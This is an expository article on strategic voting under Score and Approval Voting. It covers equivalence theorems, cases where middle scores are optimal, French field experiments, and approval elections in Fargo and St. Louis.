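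If half the group instead casts (2, 2, 0) and the other half (2, 0, 0), together they still give A 40,000 points, B 20,000 and C none. The expected totals are unchanged, so the old pivot probabilities still satisfy the ordering condition. Everyone else's best ballot depends only on those probabilities, so nobody has a reason to change. The new pattern is therefore an equilibrium with the same winners and beliefs. Splitting B's supporters in the same way removes the last middle scores. Nuñez and Laslier's Proposition 1 is the general result that any equilibrium with interior ballots has an equivalent one in which every voter casts an extremal ballot.

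The proof has to exclude mixtures that include an abstention ballot. For example, the ballot (1, 0, 0) is the average of (2, 0, 0) and the abstention ballot (0, 0, 0). An abstention ballot has zero gain, so (1, 0, 0) has half the gain of (2, 0, 0), and no strategic voter would cast it. A preliminary lemma extends this to every ballot whose mixture includes an abstention ballot. The lemma assumes that each voter has some ballot with a positive gain, which always holds under Score Voting because the honest ballot has one.

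The proof keeps the old pivot probabilities even though the new ballots add random variation to the totals. If 20,000 voters each give B 1 point, B gets exactly 20,000 points from them, but if each tosses a coin between giving 2 and 0, B's total from the group varies with a standard deviation of about 141. This variation could change the relative chances of the various ties. It makes no difference in Myerson and Weber's model, which allows any pivot probabilities that respect the order of the expected totals. In a model that calculates the chances of ties from the ballots, the proof wouldn't work as it stands.

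### From scores to approvals

When every ballot is extremal, score voting and approval voting differ only in their units. If such an equilibrium uses a 0 to 10 scale, dividing every score by 10 turns each ballot into an approval ballot. Every total is also divided by 10, so the candidates stay in the same order and the same beliefs satisfy the ordering condition. Every possible gain is divided by 10 too, so the best ballot is still the best. The result is an equilibrium under Approval Voting.

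Conversely, multiplying every ballot in an approval equilibrium by 10 gives a score equilibrium. Each voter's new ballot is the best of those that use only 0s and 10s, and no ballot with intermediate scores can beat it, because the gain from such a ballot is an average of the gains from ballots that use only 0s and 10s.

Theorem 1 generalises this. Subtracting a ballot's lowest score from every score on it does not affect who wins. If, after this subtraction, the extremal ballots of one rule are those of another multiplied by a positive constant, the two rules are strategically equivalent. By Corollary 1, Score Voting on a scale from 0 to any finite whole number is therefore strategically equivalent to Approval Voting. Scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 are then also equivalent to each other.

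Allowing more kinds of ballots can change the outcome in other cases. Under plurality voting, where a voter may mark only one candidate, the example electorate has an equilibrium in which each group votes for its favorite and C wins outright, with 30,000 votes to 20,000 each for A and B. Approval Voting adds the ballot (1, 1, 0), which is not an average of plurality ballots because each of those gives at most one point in total. A's and B's supporters now both use this ballot against C, so A and B rise to 40,000 each and the beliefs behind the old equilibrium no longer hold. New ballots can have this effect only if they are extremal, and Score Voting's ballots with middle scores never are.

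### What the equivalence means

Nuñez and Laslier call two rules strategically equivalent if, for any electorate, every equilibrium under either rule has a counterpart under the other. The two equilibria must have the same likely winners, meaning the candidates with the highest expected total, and the same pivot probabilities must justify both. Because this definition is so strict, any result about approval equilibria in the model carries over to Score Voting. For instance, Myerson and Weber found that when candidates choose their positions, Approval Voting leads to a winner at the median of the voters, so strategic Score Voting does too in the same model.

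The theorem matches the two methods' sets of equilibria, but an actual election reaches only one equilibrium. The 70,000 voters above could elect A comfortably under one method and end up in the three-way deadlock under the other. The theorem would still hold, because both equilibria exist under both methods. It does not predict which one an electorate will reach.

Matching equilibria also need not have the same totals. Consider 100 voters, of whom 30 have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, another 30 have 0, 5 and 10, and 40 strongly prefer B to the other two. If B leads and the voters think B is equally likely to tie with A and with C, the first 60 are indifferent between approving B and not. B wins with 40 approvals if none of them approves B and with 100 if they all do, while A and C have 30 each. These outcomes count as equivalent, even though B wins by 10 approvals in one and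 by 70 in the other.

The order of the losers is also less fixed than that of the winners. Two losers can't swap places between matching equilibria, because the shared pivot probabilities would have to favour each over the other. But they can tie in one equilibrium and not in the other, and equilibria that don't match can have the same winner but rank the other candidates differently.

The theorem also needs every voter to be strategic. An honest voter who would give B a 7 must round it up or down on an approval ballot, which changes the totals and perhaps the winner. The theorem also needs a large electorate, in which no single ballot alters the pivot probabilities. Nuñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters in which a middle score is the only best choice for some of them.

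### Which candidate wins

Laslier proved that, under some important conditions, strategic approval voters in a large electorate elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. If score and approval voting have the same equilibria, this result also applies to strategic score voters.

The proof starts from the Leader Rule, under which every voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates. The approvals for those two therefore add up to 100 percent of the electorate. The leader has more approvals than the runner-up, so fewer than half the voters approve the runner-up, and fewer still approve any other candidate. Each of these trailing candidates is approved by exactly the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. So fewer than half the voters prefer any given rival to the leader, which makes the leader the Condorcet winner.

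The first equilibrium of the 70,000 voters shows the pattern. A's 38,000 approvals equal the votes A would win against B alone, while B's 32,000 and C's 30,000 equal the votes each would win against A alone. Laslier derived his rule from counting errors, but the ordering condition leads voters to make the same comparisons, so the argument also holds in Nuñez and Laslier's model and extends to Score Voting.

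The result assumes that no voter is indifferent between two candidates and that no two candidates have the same expected total. It also assumes that one opponent would do better than all the others in a two-way contest against the Condorcet winner. The election with A and C at 30 each violates this last condition, but B, the Condorcet winner, still wins. The condition on ties matters more. Laslier states that the equilibrium electing the Condorcet winner is the only one, but his proof considers only totals without ties. In Myerson and Weber's looser model, the three-way deadlock is an equilibrium for an electorate whose Condorcet winner is A.

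Some electorates have no Condorcet winner. For example, suppose 40 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Suppose also that the first poll puts A first, B second and C last, and that everyone follows the Leader Rule after each poll.

| Poll | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 65 | 35 | 60 |
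| Third | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| Fourth | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Fifth | 65 | 75 | 25 |
| Sixth | 65 | 35 | 25 |

The sixth poll has the same order as the first, so the cycle starts again. A majority always prefers some other candidate to the poll leader and will approve that candidate. Laslier concludes that any equilibrium in such an electorate must involve a tie, either between the top two candidates or for second place.

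Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, test the Condorcet result in a more demanding setting, a *Poisson game*, where the number of voters is random and the chances of ties follow from the ballots instead of from an assumed ordering. They prove that in three-candidate approval elections with a Condorcet winner, there is always an equilibrium that elects that winner. But in simulated elections, 34.3 percent of voters were in a position where approving their second choice depended on how much they liked that candidate, which never matters in Laslier's model.

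Other equilibria can elect someone else. Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet consistency of approval voting*, constructed a Poisson game in which a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters loses an approval election in equilibrium. The ordering condition can fail in these games. In one class of equilibria, the most likely tie is between the candidates with the highest and lowest expected totals, which the condition rules out, so voters focus on that contest.

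Such failures seem to be rare. Durand and colleagues drew 10,000 electorates at random and found that, of those with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1 percent had an equilibrium of this class that elected anyone else. They also simulated campaigns in which a fraction of voters revised their ballots after each poll. When there was a Condorcet winner, she won 99.96 percent of the time under Approval Voting and 66.1 percent under plurality. When there was none, only 19.3 percent of the approval campaigns settled down. Nuñez and Laslier's theorem doesn't cover Poisson games, so these figures describe Approval Voting and are only suggestive for Score Voting.

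## When a middle score is the best choice

The argument for giving every candidate either the top or the bottom score assumes that each extra point has the same value to the voter as the one before. This is roughly true in a large election, where nobody can predict the gap between the leaders to within a few points, but a member of a small committee may know the gap almost exactly. Giving her second choice a few tenths of a point might be enough for that candidate to beat her last choice, and a higher score might only make her favourite lose.

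### Two possible totals

Smith gives an example in which scores run from 0 to 1, with fractions allowed. A voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C. She knows only that the other ballots add up to either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2).

| Her ballot | Others total (1, 1.1, 1) | Others total (0, 1.1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1.1, 1): A wins | (1, 1.1, 1.2): C wins |
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2.1, 1): B wins | (1, 2.1, 1.2): B wins |
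| (1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 1.6, 1): A wins | (1, 1.6, 1.2): B wins |

The ballot (1, 0.5, 0) gives the voter the best possible result in both cases. It elects A when A can win. When A starts from 0, even a full point leaves A behind B's 1.1, so B is the best result she can get.

No ballot of only 0s and 1s does as well. If the other voters' scores for A, B and C total (1, 1.1, 1), she must score A more than 0.1 above B to elect A, so such a ballot has to give B a 0. If they total (0, 1.1, 1.2), she must score B more than 0.1 above C to elect B, so it has to give B a 1. It can't do both, but a ballot with A at 1, C at 0 and B anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 elects A in the first case and B in the second.

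If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her expected utility is 5 with B at 0, 5 with B at 1, and 7.5 with B at 0.5. Under the linear formula, scoring B at 0.5 would give her the average of the other two expected utilities, which is 5.

### One known ballot and one unknown

Middle scores can also be best for a voter who knows much less. Smith simulated an election with three voters. One ballot is known to be (0, 0.798, 0.618), and another consists of three independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The third voter has utilities of 1, 0.832 and 0 for A, B and C. She gives A a 1 and C a 0, and must choose a score for B. The expected utilities below come from 25 million simulated elections, and the winning chances follow from the same assumptions.

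| Score for B | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.4% | 27.9% | 11.7% | 0.8359 |
| 0.58 | 19.1% | 79.3% | 1.5% | 0.8512 |
| 0.83 (honest) | 6.9% | 93.1% | 0% | 0.8436 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% | 0.8354 |

If she gives B 0.82, B leads C by a full point before the random ballot is counted. That ballot can change the gap by at most a point, so C has no chance, and raising B's score above 0.82 only takes wins from A. Lowering it to about 0.58, the best score in the simulation, lets C win 1.5 percent of the time but nearly triples A's chances. The honest ballot does better here than both exaggerated ones, though it isn't the best.

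### Seven strategic voters

Both elections above take the other voters' ballots as given. In Nuñez and Laslier's example, which uses a scale of 0 to 2, all seven voters vote strategically.

| Voters | Utilities for A, B, C | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6, 1, 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Two | 0, 6, 1 | (0, 2, 1) |
| One | 0, 1, 6 | (0, 0, 2) |
| One | 0, 3, 6 | (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2) or (0, 2, 2), with equal chances |

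Without the last voter, A has 6 points and B and C have 4 each. The last voter always brings C up to 6, and her random choice brings B to 4, 5 or 6. Either A and C tie or all three do, and a random draw picks the winner. Both ties are worth 3 to her on average, so she loses nothing by choosing at random.

Her randomising creates a problem for the two voters who like B best. Here is what one of them can expect from each possible score for C, given that she scores A at 0 and B at 2:

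| Her score for C | B ends on 4 or 5 | B ends on 6 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins: 0 | A and B tie: 3 | 1 |
| 1 | A and C tie: 0.5 | All three tie: 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 2 | C wins: 1 | C wins: 1 | 1 |

A score of 1 for C is strictly better than either end of the scale. It keeps C level with A, whom the voter likes least, while still letting B catch C. But it exaggerates her support for C. Her utility for C is a sixth of her utility for B, or a third of a point on this scale, so an honest score would round to 0.

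The example needs exact ties, but the equilibrium doesn't require voters to be infallible. Nuñez and Laslier prove that it is a "perfect" equilibrium, meaning the limit of equilibria in which every voter has a small chance of casting each possible ballot by mistake. They add that the randomising voter isn't essential, because voters unsure of one another's preferences would face the same problem.

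### Why the voter has to be uncertain

Smith's Theorem 4 shows that a voter who knows all the other ballots never needs a middle score. Let X be the best candidate she can elect with any ballot. She takes a ballot that elects X, raises X and everyone she likes better to the top score, and lowers everyone else to the bottom. X's margin over the candidates she likes less can't shrink, and no candidate she likes better can overtake X, because X is the best she can elect. So X still wins. Smith repeats the theorem in an undated web article, *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, and notes that knowing the other voters' totals is enough.

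In the example with two possible totals, a voter who knew the others' totals were (1, 1.1, 1) would vote (1, 0, 0), and one who knew they were (0, 1.1, 1.2) would vote (1, 1, 0). In the seven-voter election, a supporter of B would give C a 0 if she knew the last voter would give B a 2, and a 2 if she knew he would not. A middle score helps her only because she has to cast one ballot for several situations that call for different ones.

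### Two allied camps

Ossipoff recommends middle scores even in large public elections, in a situation called the chicken dilemma. Suppose 32,000 voters like A best, 28,000 like B best and 40,000 like C best. A's and B's supporters like each other's candidate second and can't stand C. If all of them approve both A and B, the two tie at 60,000, and a few voters who approve only their favorite decide which of the two wins. If too many do this, C wins. Nagel (2006) argues that this tension produced the tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr in the 1800 US presidential election, when each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes.

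Ossipoff's answer, which he credits to Forest Simmons, is for A's camp to give B a fraction of the top score, large enough for B to beat C if B's camp is bigger than A's, but not otherwise. With C at 40,000, the right fraction is a third, since two equal camps of 30,000 would then leave B with 30,000 + 10,000, tied with C. The table shows the results, in thousands of votes, when A's camp gives B a third and B's camp gives A nothing.

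| Camps of A, B and C | Totals for A, B and C | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 32, 40 | 28, 41.3, 40 | B |
| 32, 28, 40 | 32, 38.7, 40 | C |
| 34, 30, 36 | 34, 41.3, 36 | B |
| 26, 30, 44 | 26, 38.7, 44 | C |

Suppose A, B and C have 32,000, 28,000 and 40,000 supporters. If A's supporters give B a third of a vote but B's supporters give A nothing, C, the last choice of B's supporters, wins. If they had also given A a third, A would have won with 41,300 votes. The threat of electing C is meant to keep them cooperative. But the right fraction depends on C's support. A third is too much when C has 36,000 supporters, because the smaller camp then wins by holding back, and too little when C has 44,000. Ossipoff calls the choice guesswork, and in *Approval/Score Voting Details* (2012) suggests that a camp lean high or low depending on which mistake it minds more.

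Voters can get the same effect under Approval Voting by randomizing. If each of A's 32,000 supporters approves B with a probability of one third, B gets about 10,700 extra votes, give or take a hundred or so. Ossipoff makes the same point and suggests that approval voters draw numbered slips of paper from a bag. The randomness matters only for plans that depend on very small margins. For example, two cooperative camps might give each other's candidate 0.99 of the top score, so that the bigger camp wins. With camps of 32,000 and 28,000, A would beat B by 40 votes. Drawing lots instead would give that margin a standard deviation of about 24 votes, so B would win about one time in twenty.

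A's supporters might not stick to the plan. A camp of 32,000 can move the totals by thousands of votes, so a middle score can be its best choice for the same reason it can be for a single voter in a committee. But each member controls only one ballot, and for her the linear formula holds. If B's camp gives A nothing, A's total stays at 32,000 and the only close race is between B and C. Every supporter of A then does best by giving B the top score, whatever the camp has agreed. Ossipoff accepts that this is the optimal strategy, "strictly speaking", for a voter who finds B acceptable and C unacceptable. He presents the fractional score as a policy for a whole faction, backed by public agreements and the prospect of retaliation at the next election. In a large electorate, it therefore works only if the faction can hold its members to it.

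In a reply to Ossipoff on the Election-Methods mailing list, Jameson wrote that Bouton and Castanheira's *One Person, Many Votes* (2012) had formalised the approach. The most important difference is that the majority in their model is divided partly because its members have different information about which candidate is better, so they have a common interest in finding out. Bouton and Castanheira say that when preferences are fixed, as they are for Ossipoff's camps, voters can't overcome the coordination problem and an inferior candidate may win. In another post, about laboratory elections with a divided majority, Jameson estimated that in a large, evenly split electorate the dilemma would arise a "significant but not overwhelming portion of the time", and that large numbers would, if anything, make cooperation harder.

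Ossipoff also recommends a middle score for a voter who isn't sure whether a candidate deserves approval, such as 7 or 8 out of 10 if she is 75 percent sure. This limits her loss if she is wrong, but it also lowers her average gain. If each point gains her one unit when she is right and loses her one unit when she is wrong, a voter who is 75 percent sure gains half a unit per point on average. A score of 10 therefore gains her 5 units on average, compared with 3.75 for a score of 7.5.

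### How quickly the exceptions fade

For a single voter, the advantage of a middle score comes from near-ties among three candidates, where half the points may be enough to lift B past C without lifting B past A. When only two candidates are in contention, half the points have half the effect.

Lomax and Smith, in *Personal Utility vs Strategy Analysis of "Range-2" three-candidate election*, measure the effect for ballots scored from 0 to 2. Their voter has a utility of 20 for A, 0 for C and something in between for B. They list every combination of the other voters' totals in which her ballot could matter, and treat each three-way near-tie as *T* times as likely as each two-way near-tie. If *T* is 0, the ballot (2, 1, 0) is worth exactly the average of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0). For any *T* above 0, (2, 1, 0) is the best of the three over a range of utilities for B. The table shows that range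 and the largest average gain (2, 1, 0) can give her over the better of the other two ballots, across all the listed combinations.

| *T* | Utilities for B that favour a middle score | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 to 15.4 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 to 11.4 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 10.12 to 10.17 | 0.003 |

As *T* falls, the range narrows towards 10, the voter's average utility, where the mean-utility rule has her indifferent anyway.

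*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) proves that if *n* voters rank the candidates at random and each rank earns a fixed number of points, the chance of a tie among *k* candidates, where such a tie is possible, shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2. So the chance of a two-way tie falls as 1/√*n* and of a three-way tie as 1/*n*. Xia also reports a result by Marchant that three-way ties under Approval Voting become rarer at the same 1/*n* rate. *T* should therefore fall as 1/√*n*. Four times as many voters would halve *T* and, once *T* is small, roughly halve both the range of utilities and the largest gain.

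When all three candidates are equally popular, three-way near-ties become rarer than two-way ones only slowly as the electorate grows. If one candidate trails in the polls, Smith's bell-curve model makes three-way near-ties exponentially rarer than near-ties between the two leaders. The exception is a hopeless candidate, whose most likely tie in that model may include everyone. Smith concedes in a footnote that the best ballot might then use a middle score. But he argues that if votes come in correlated blocs of a thousand or so, the totals vary much more, and near-ties among three or more candidates become rare even in this case.

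## How people score candidates in practice

Most people who have tried Score Voting use middle scores, even though a middle score usually reduces a voter's influence in a large election. The best evidence comes from France, where researchers at polling stations let people who had just cast their official vote in the 2012 and 2017 presidential elections vote again under other methods.

### France, 2012

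Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, describe the first of these experiments. Of the 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations, 2,340 took part. Each filled in an approval ballot for the ten candidates and then a score ballot. The scores ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Etienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg, and a blank counted as 0. Conservative voters were less willing to take part, so the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national result, using only the 1,294 on which people had also reported their official vote.

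*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports the scores voters gave to ten candidates. On the 0 to 2 scale, 61 percent were 0s, 22 percent were 1s and 17 percent were 2s, so the average ballot had about two 1s. On the 0 to 20 scale, more than half of the scores were neither 0 nor 20, and only 2.9 percent were 20s. That is an average of 0.29 20s per ballot, so at least seven in ten voters gave nobody the top score. Their ballots had less weight than even an honest ballot as defined here.

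On the 0 to 20 scale, the most common score after 0 was 10, and two thirds of all scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. French schools mark out of 20, and 10 is often the pass mark in exams, which may explain some of this pattern. When the researchers sorted the 21 possible scores into three equal bands, the shares were 60, 23 and 17 percent, almost the same as on the 0 to 2 scale, so voters seem to have used the longer scale as a finer version of the shorter one.

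Voters' approvals didn't follow any one cutoff on the score scale. On the 0 to 2 scale, 53 percent approved at least one candidate they gave only a 1. On the −1 to 1 scale, 73 percent approved only candidates they gave the top score.

Only differences between scores count, so a strategic voter would treat −1, 0 and 1 like 0, 1 and 2, but the French voters did not. The average score was 0.56 in Saint-Etienne, which used 0 to 2, and 0.82 in Louvigny, which used −1 to 1, after adding 1 to each Louvigny score. Part of the gap arose because a blank counted as 0, which was the middle score in Louvigny and the bottom score in Saint-Etienne. But lesser-known candidates also received the top score more often in Louvigny, where it was the only positive one. Marine Le Pen of the far right, whom many voters rejected outright, came fifth on the 0 to 2 scale and eighth on the −1 to 1 scale. François Hollande,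 who won the real election, came first on every scale.

### France, 2017

Each town used a different scale in 2012, so differences between scales could have reflected differences between towns. In 2017, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon addressed this by handing out different score ballots at random within the same polling stations (*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, 2020). They also counted a blank as the lowest score on the scale. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, in Normandy, 661 people took part, just over half of those who voted there. Each cast an approval ballot and a score ballot, which used a scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

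| | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Only end scores, all 11 candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only end scores, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Both ends of the scale used | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The figures for the five major candidates are the better test, because a strategic voter can give a hopeless candidate any score without losing influence. Even for these candidates, more than 80 percent of ballots had at least one middle score. A strategic voter would use only the end scores on either scale, and random assignment should have put about as many strategic voters in one group as in the other. So the drop in end-score ballots, from 18 percent on the shorter scale to 8.7 percent on the longer one, suggests that about half of those on the shorter scale came from people who would have used a middle score if the scale had offered more of them.

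Some of the remaining 8.7 percent were probably honest. A voter who liked Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Benoît Hamon, the two main candidates of the left, equally well and despised the other three would honestly give two 5s and three 0s. The expected number of such voters depends on how opinions cluster. If voters' utilities for the five candidates were independent and uniformly distributed, and everyone rounded their honest scores to the nearest whole number, 3.7 percent of ballots would have only end scores on the 0 to 3 scale and 0.8 percent on the 0 to 5 scale. The actual shares were five and eleven times as high. But political opinions do cluster, and the ballots alone don't show whether a voter exaggerated or felt strongly. The count also misses partial exaggeration, such as lowering an honest 2 to a 1.

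Instead of exaggerating, many voters left part of the scale unused. On the 0 to 5 scale, 35 percent did so, nearly always because they gave nobody a 5. A ballot whose highest score is 4 has at most four fifths of the possible weight between any two candidates. Baujard and colleagues think these voters were grading the candidates and withheld the top score from any they felt didn't deserve it. They count this against longer scales, since voters who hold back have less influence than voters who don't.

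Voters gave the bottom score more readily than the top one. Among people who approved Emmanuel Macron, 44 percent gave him a middle score on the 0 to 3 scale, and 73 percent did on the 0 to 5 scale. Among people who didn't approve Le Pen, only 7 percent gave her a middle score on either scale.

For most candidates, the share of voters who approved them was close to the share who scored them in the upper half of the scale. Macron, for example, was approved by 48 percent of voters, scored 2 or 3 by 48 percent of those using the shorter scale, and scored 3 or more by 51 percent of those using the 0 to 5 scale. Approving only candidates scored in the upper half is a stricter standard than the mean-utility rule would set. The five major candidates averaged about 1.7 on the 0 to 5 scale, so if the scores are taken as utilities, a typical voter following that rule would have approved a major candidate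 she scored at 2.

In Strasbourg, the researchers tested negative scores again, with 1,016 participants and four scales. Blanks now counted as the lowest score, so they could no longer help little-known candidates. Those candidates still did better on the −1 to 1 scale than on the 0 to 2 scale. After the same one-point adjustment, Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.37 on the −1 to 1 scale, compared with 0.14 on the 0 to 2 scale, while Le Pen's average barely changed. The top two also changed places, with Mélenchon ahead of Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the 0 to 2 scale and Hamon ahead by 1.28 to 1.21 on the −1 to 1 scale. About 250 people used each scale, so chance may have contributed to the reversal, but chance alone is unlikely to explain Hamon's gain.

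Researchers ran further experiments during the 2022 election. Samuel Ferey mentions them in his preface to a reissue of the 2014 paper by Baujard and colleagues and hopes for a comparison that would test whether the 2012 results hold up.

### Would people vote this way if it counted?

The French score ballots had no effect on who was elected. Participants knew this, and most had never used such a ballot before. In a footnote, Baujard and colleagues say they would expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method, because parties and the press would explain how to use it.

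Laboratory experiments pay participants according to who wins, so their votes have consequences. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, found that rational-choice theory predicted individual approval ballots very well but did poorly for two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out. Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, compared a laboratory experiment with the 2012 polling-station ballots. People in the laboratory used the different scales in similar ways, but voters at the polling stations did not. The paper suggests that a score, especially a negative one, may mean something different to people when they give it to a real politician.

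Laboratory groups are also small, so each vote has a fair chance of deciding the result. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, explain why this could matter. They assume that people get some satisfaction from voting in a way they believe is ethical, whether or not their vote decides anything. As the chance of deciding the result falls, self-interest counts for less and this satisfaction for relatively more. The people who still vote are also increasingly those who care most about voting ethically. The paper's experimental results were consistent with both parts of the argument.

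Their theory is about choosing between a selfish option and a moral one, but it applies to exaggeration if voters think they ought to score candidates honestly. The voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 expects to gain by exaggerating in an electorate of any size, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. If the chance of a near-tie is one in a million per point, exaggerating raises her expected utility by about 0.000012, while electing her favourite instead of her last choice would raise her utility by 10, so even a slight preference for honesty outweighs the gain from exaggerating.

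The same reasoning can also favour exaggeration. A voter who feels a duty to keep a dangerous candidate out, or who enjoys giving him a 0, gets that satisfaction however large the electorate is. So in a large election, the expected gain is too small to determine by itself how people will score. Much depends on what they think a score is for and on the advice they hear. The French ballots could not decide anything, so they are a good guide to how people score when they are only expressing their views, but a weaker guide to how people would score in a campaign where parties ask for 10s.

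### Fargo and St. Louis

Approval voting has been used in binding public elections. Fargo adopted it in 2018 with more than 63 percent of the vote, after two city commissioners had won in 2016 with 15 and 16 percent (MPR News, 2026). The city used it in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In *Approval Voting in North Dakota*, Oxendahl (2025) told legislators considering a ban on the method that Fargo was the only place in the state using it. After the ban, Fargo returned to ordinary ballots with its June 2026 election. In St. Louis, 68 percent of voters backed an approval primary followed by a runoff between the top two, the League of Women Voters reported. The city first used it for mayor in 2021 and used it again in March 2025.

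The website approval.vote has a page on each of the following races.

| Race | Named candidates | Places to fill | Ballots | Approvals per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 7 | 2 | 18,805 | 2.28 |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1 | 15,090 | 1.59 |
| Fargo commission, 2022 | 15 | 2 | 15,090 | 3.08 |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 7 | 2 | 14,781 | 2.21 |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 primary | 4 | 2 | 44,571 | 1.56 |
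| St. Louis mayor, 2025 primary | 4 | 2 | 34,945 | 1.40 |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 primary | 3 | 2 | 33,667 | 1.23 |

Some published averages for Fargo are lower. The Center for Election Science's *Fargo's first approval voting election results and voter experience*, from a group that campaigns for approval voting, gives 1.8 approvals per ballot for 2020 and puts the winners' support at 44 and 42 percent of ballots. Those percentages imply about 23,600 ballots. With the count of 18,805 ballots that Reform Fargo's *Frequently Asked Questions* also reports, the winners' shares are 55 and 53 percent. On either ballot count, people marked more candidates than in 2018, when they could vote for at most two and marked 1.6 on average.

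In the 2025 St. Louis races, most voters approved only one candidate. Those voting for mayor approved an average of 1.40 candidates, and since every ballot with more than one approval has at least one extra, at least 60 percent must have approved only one. For comptroller, the figure is at least 77 percent. An opinion poll put the share at 60 percent for Fargo's 2022 mayoral race. Jed Limke, a supporter of the Fargo system, told MPR News (2022), "If you only believe in one candidate, then only vote for one."

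A voter can approve only one candidate and still be voting strategically. Under the Leader Rule, a voter whose favourite leads the polls should approve nobody else. The rule can also be tested against vote totals. It has every voter approve exactly one of the top two candidates, so their totals should add up to 100 percent of the ballots. In Fargo's 2022 race for mayor, Tim Mahoney had 64.6 percent and Arlette Preston 32.1, a total of 96.7. The top two had a combined 103.4 percent in the 2021 St. Louis primary and 97.6 in the 2025 race for comptroller. On the 2012 French approval ballots, which did not count toward the election, Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy had a combined 89.9.

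The fit is striking but is weak evidence about individual voters, since one who approves both leaders offsets one who approves neither. Only the Fargo mayoral race has a single winner, as the rule assumes. In the St. Louis primaries the top two advance, so a strategic voter should worry about a tie for second place. A better test would count how many people approved exactly one of the two leaders. This is possible for the 2025 St. Louis races, where approval.vote uses the city's records of individual ballots.

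## What happens when only some voters exaggerate

The French experiments suggest that a real score election would include both honest and exaggerated ballots. In an example election with 100 voters, 55 have utilities of 10, 7 and 0 for A, B and C, and 45 have utilities of 7, 10 and 0. Everyone knows that C can't win. If all the voters score honestly, A gets 55 × 10 + 45 × 7 = 865 points and B gets 55 × 7 + 45 × 10 = 835.

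Each ballot scores A and B 3 points apart, so A's lead of 30 comes from having ten more supporters. A supporter of B who switches from (7, 10, 0) to (0, 10, 0) widens the gap on her ballot to 10 points and cuts A's lead by 7. After four such switches the lead is 2, and a fifth elects B by 835 to 830. One exaggerator has as much influence between A and B as three and a third honest voters. With 100,000 voters in the same proportions, 4,286 exaggerators would elect B, fewer than one in ten of B's supporters.

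A's supporters can exaggerate too, by switching to (10, 0, 0).

| Exaggerators among A's 55 | Exaggerators among B's 45 | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 865 | 835 | A |
| 0 | 5 | 830 | 835 | B |
| 11 | 15 | 760 | 758 | A |
| 11 | 16 | 753 | 758 | B |
| 55 | 45 | 550 | 450 | A |

B wins only if B has at least five more exaggerators than A. When the same share of each camp exaggerates, A's lead grows because A's camp is larger. In a 2004 exit poll, about 26 percent of score voters cast top-and-bottom ballots, according to *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, a page on Smith's website. If that share of each camp exaggerated, A would lead by about 48 points.

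One candidate's voters could easily be more likely to exaggerate than another's. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, argues for a rival method that uses rankings, and gives some reasons for such a difference. Voters may fear that their candidate will come second if they are honest, or the candidate may have promised them something valuable, such as a tax break.

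Exaggeration can also backfire. If A's supporters apply the mean-utility rule without leaving out C, each gives B a 10, because her honest score of 7 for B is above her average of 5.7. Her ballot then no longer gives A 3 points more than B. If eleven of them did this and everyone else scored honestly, B would win by 868 to 865.

### Whose preferences count for more

Honest scoring by design gives more weight to voters who see a larger gap between the contenders. Suppose A's 55 supporters have utilities of 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for a third candidate, while B's 45 supporters have utilities of 4, 10 and 0. With honest ballots B wins by 890 to 730, although most voters prefer A. Electing B instead of A lowers the utility of A's supporters by 2 units each, or 110 in all, and raises that of B's supporters by 6 units each, or 270 in all.

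This result depends on A's supporters staying honest. Each supporter who lowers B's score to 0 cuts B's 160-point lead by 8 points, so 21 of them could elect A if B's supporters didn't respond. If everyone exaggerates, A wins by 550 to 450.

Darlington gives an extreme example with 99 voters and a scale of 0 to 100. In it, 98 voters rate A one point above B, and the last voter gives A a 0 and B a 100. B wins by 2 points, although 98 of the 99 prefer A. If the last voter's scores are honest, the outcome favors one voter who cares a great deal over 98 who are nearly indifferent. Darlington worries that a single exaggerator would cast the same ballot, and nothing in the count would distinguish it from an honest one. But A would win if any one of the 98 lowered B's score by 3 points.

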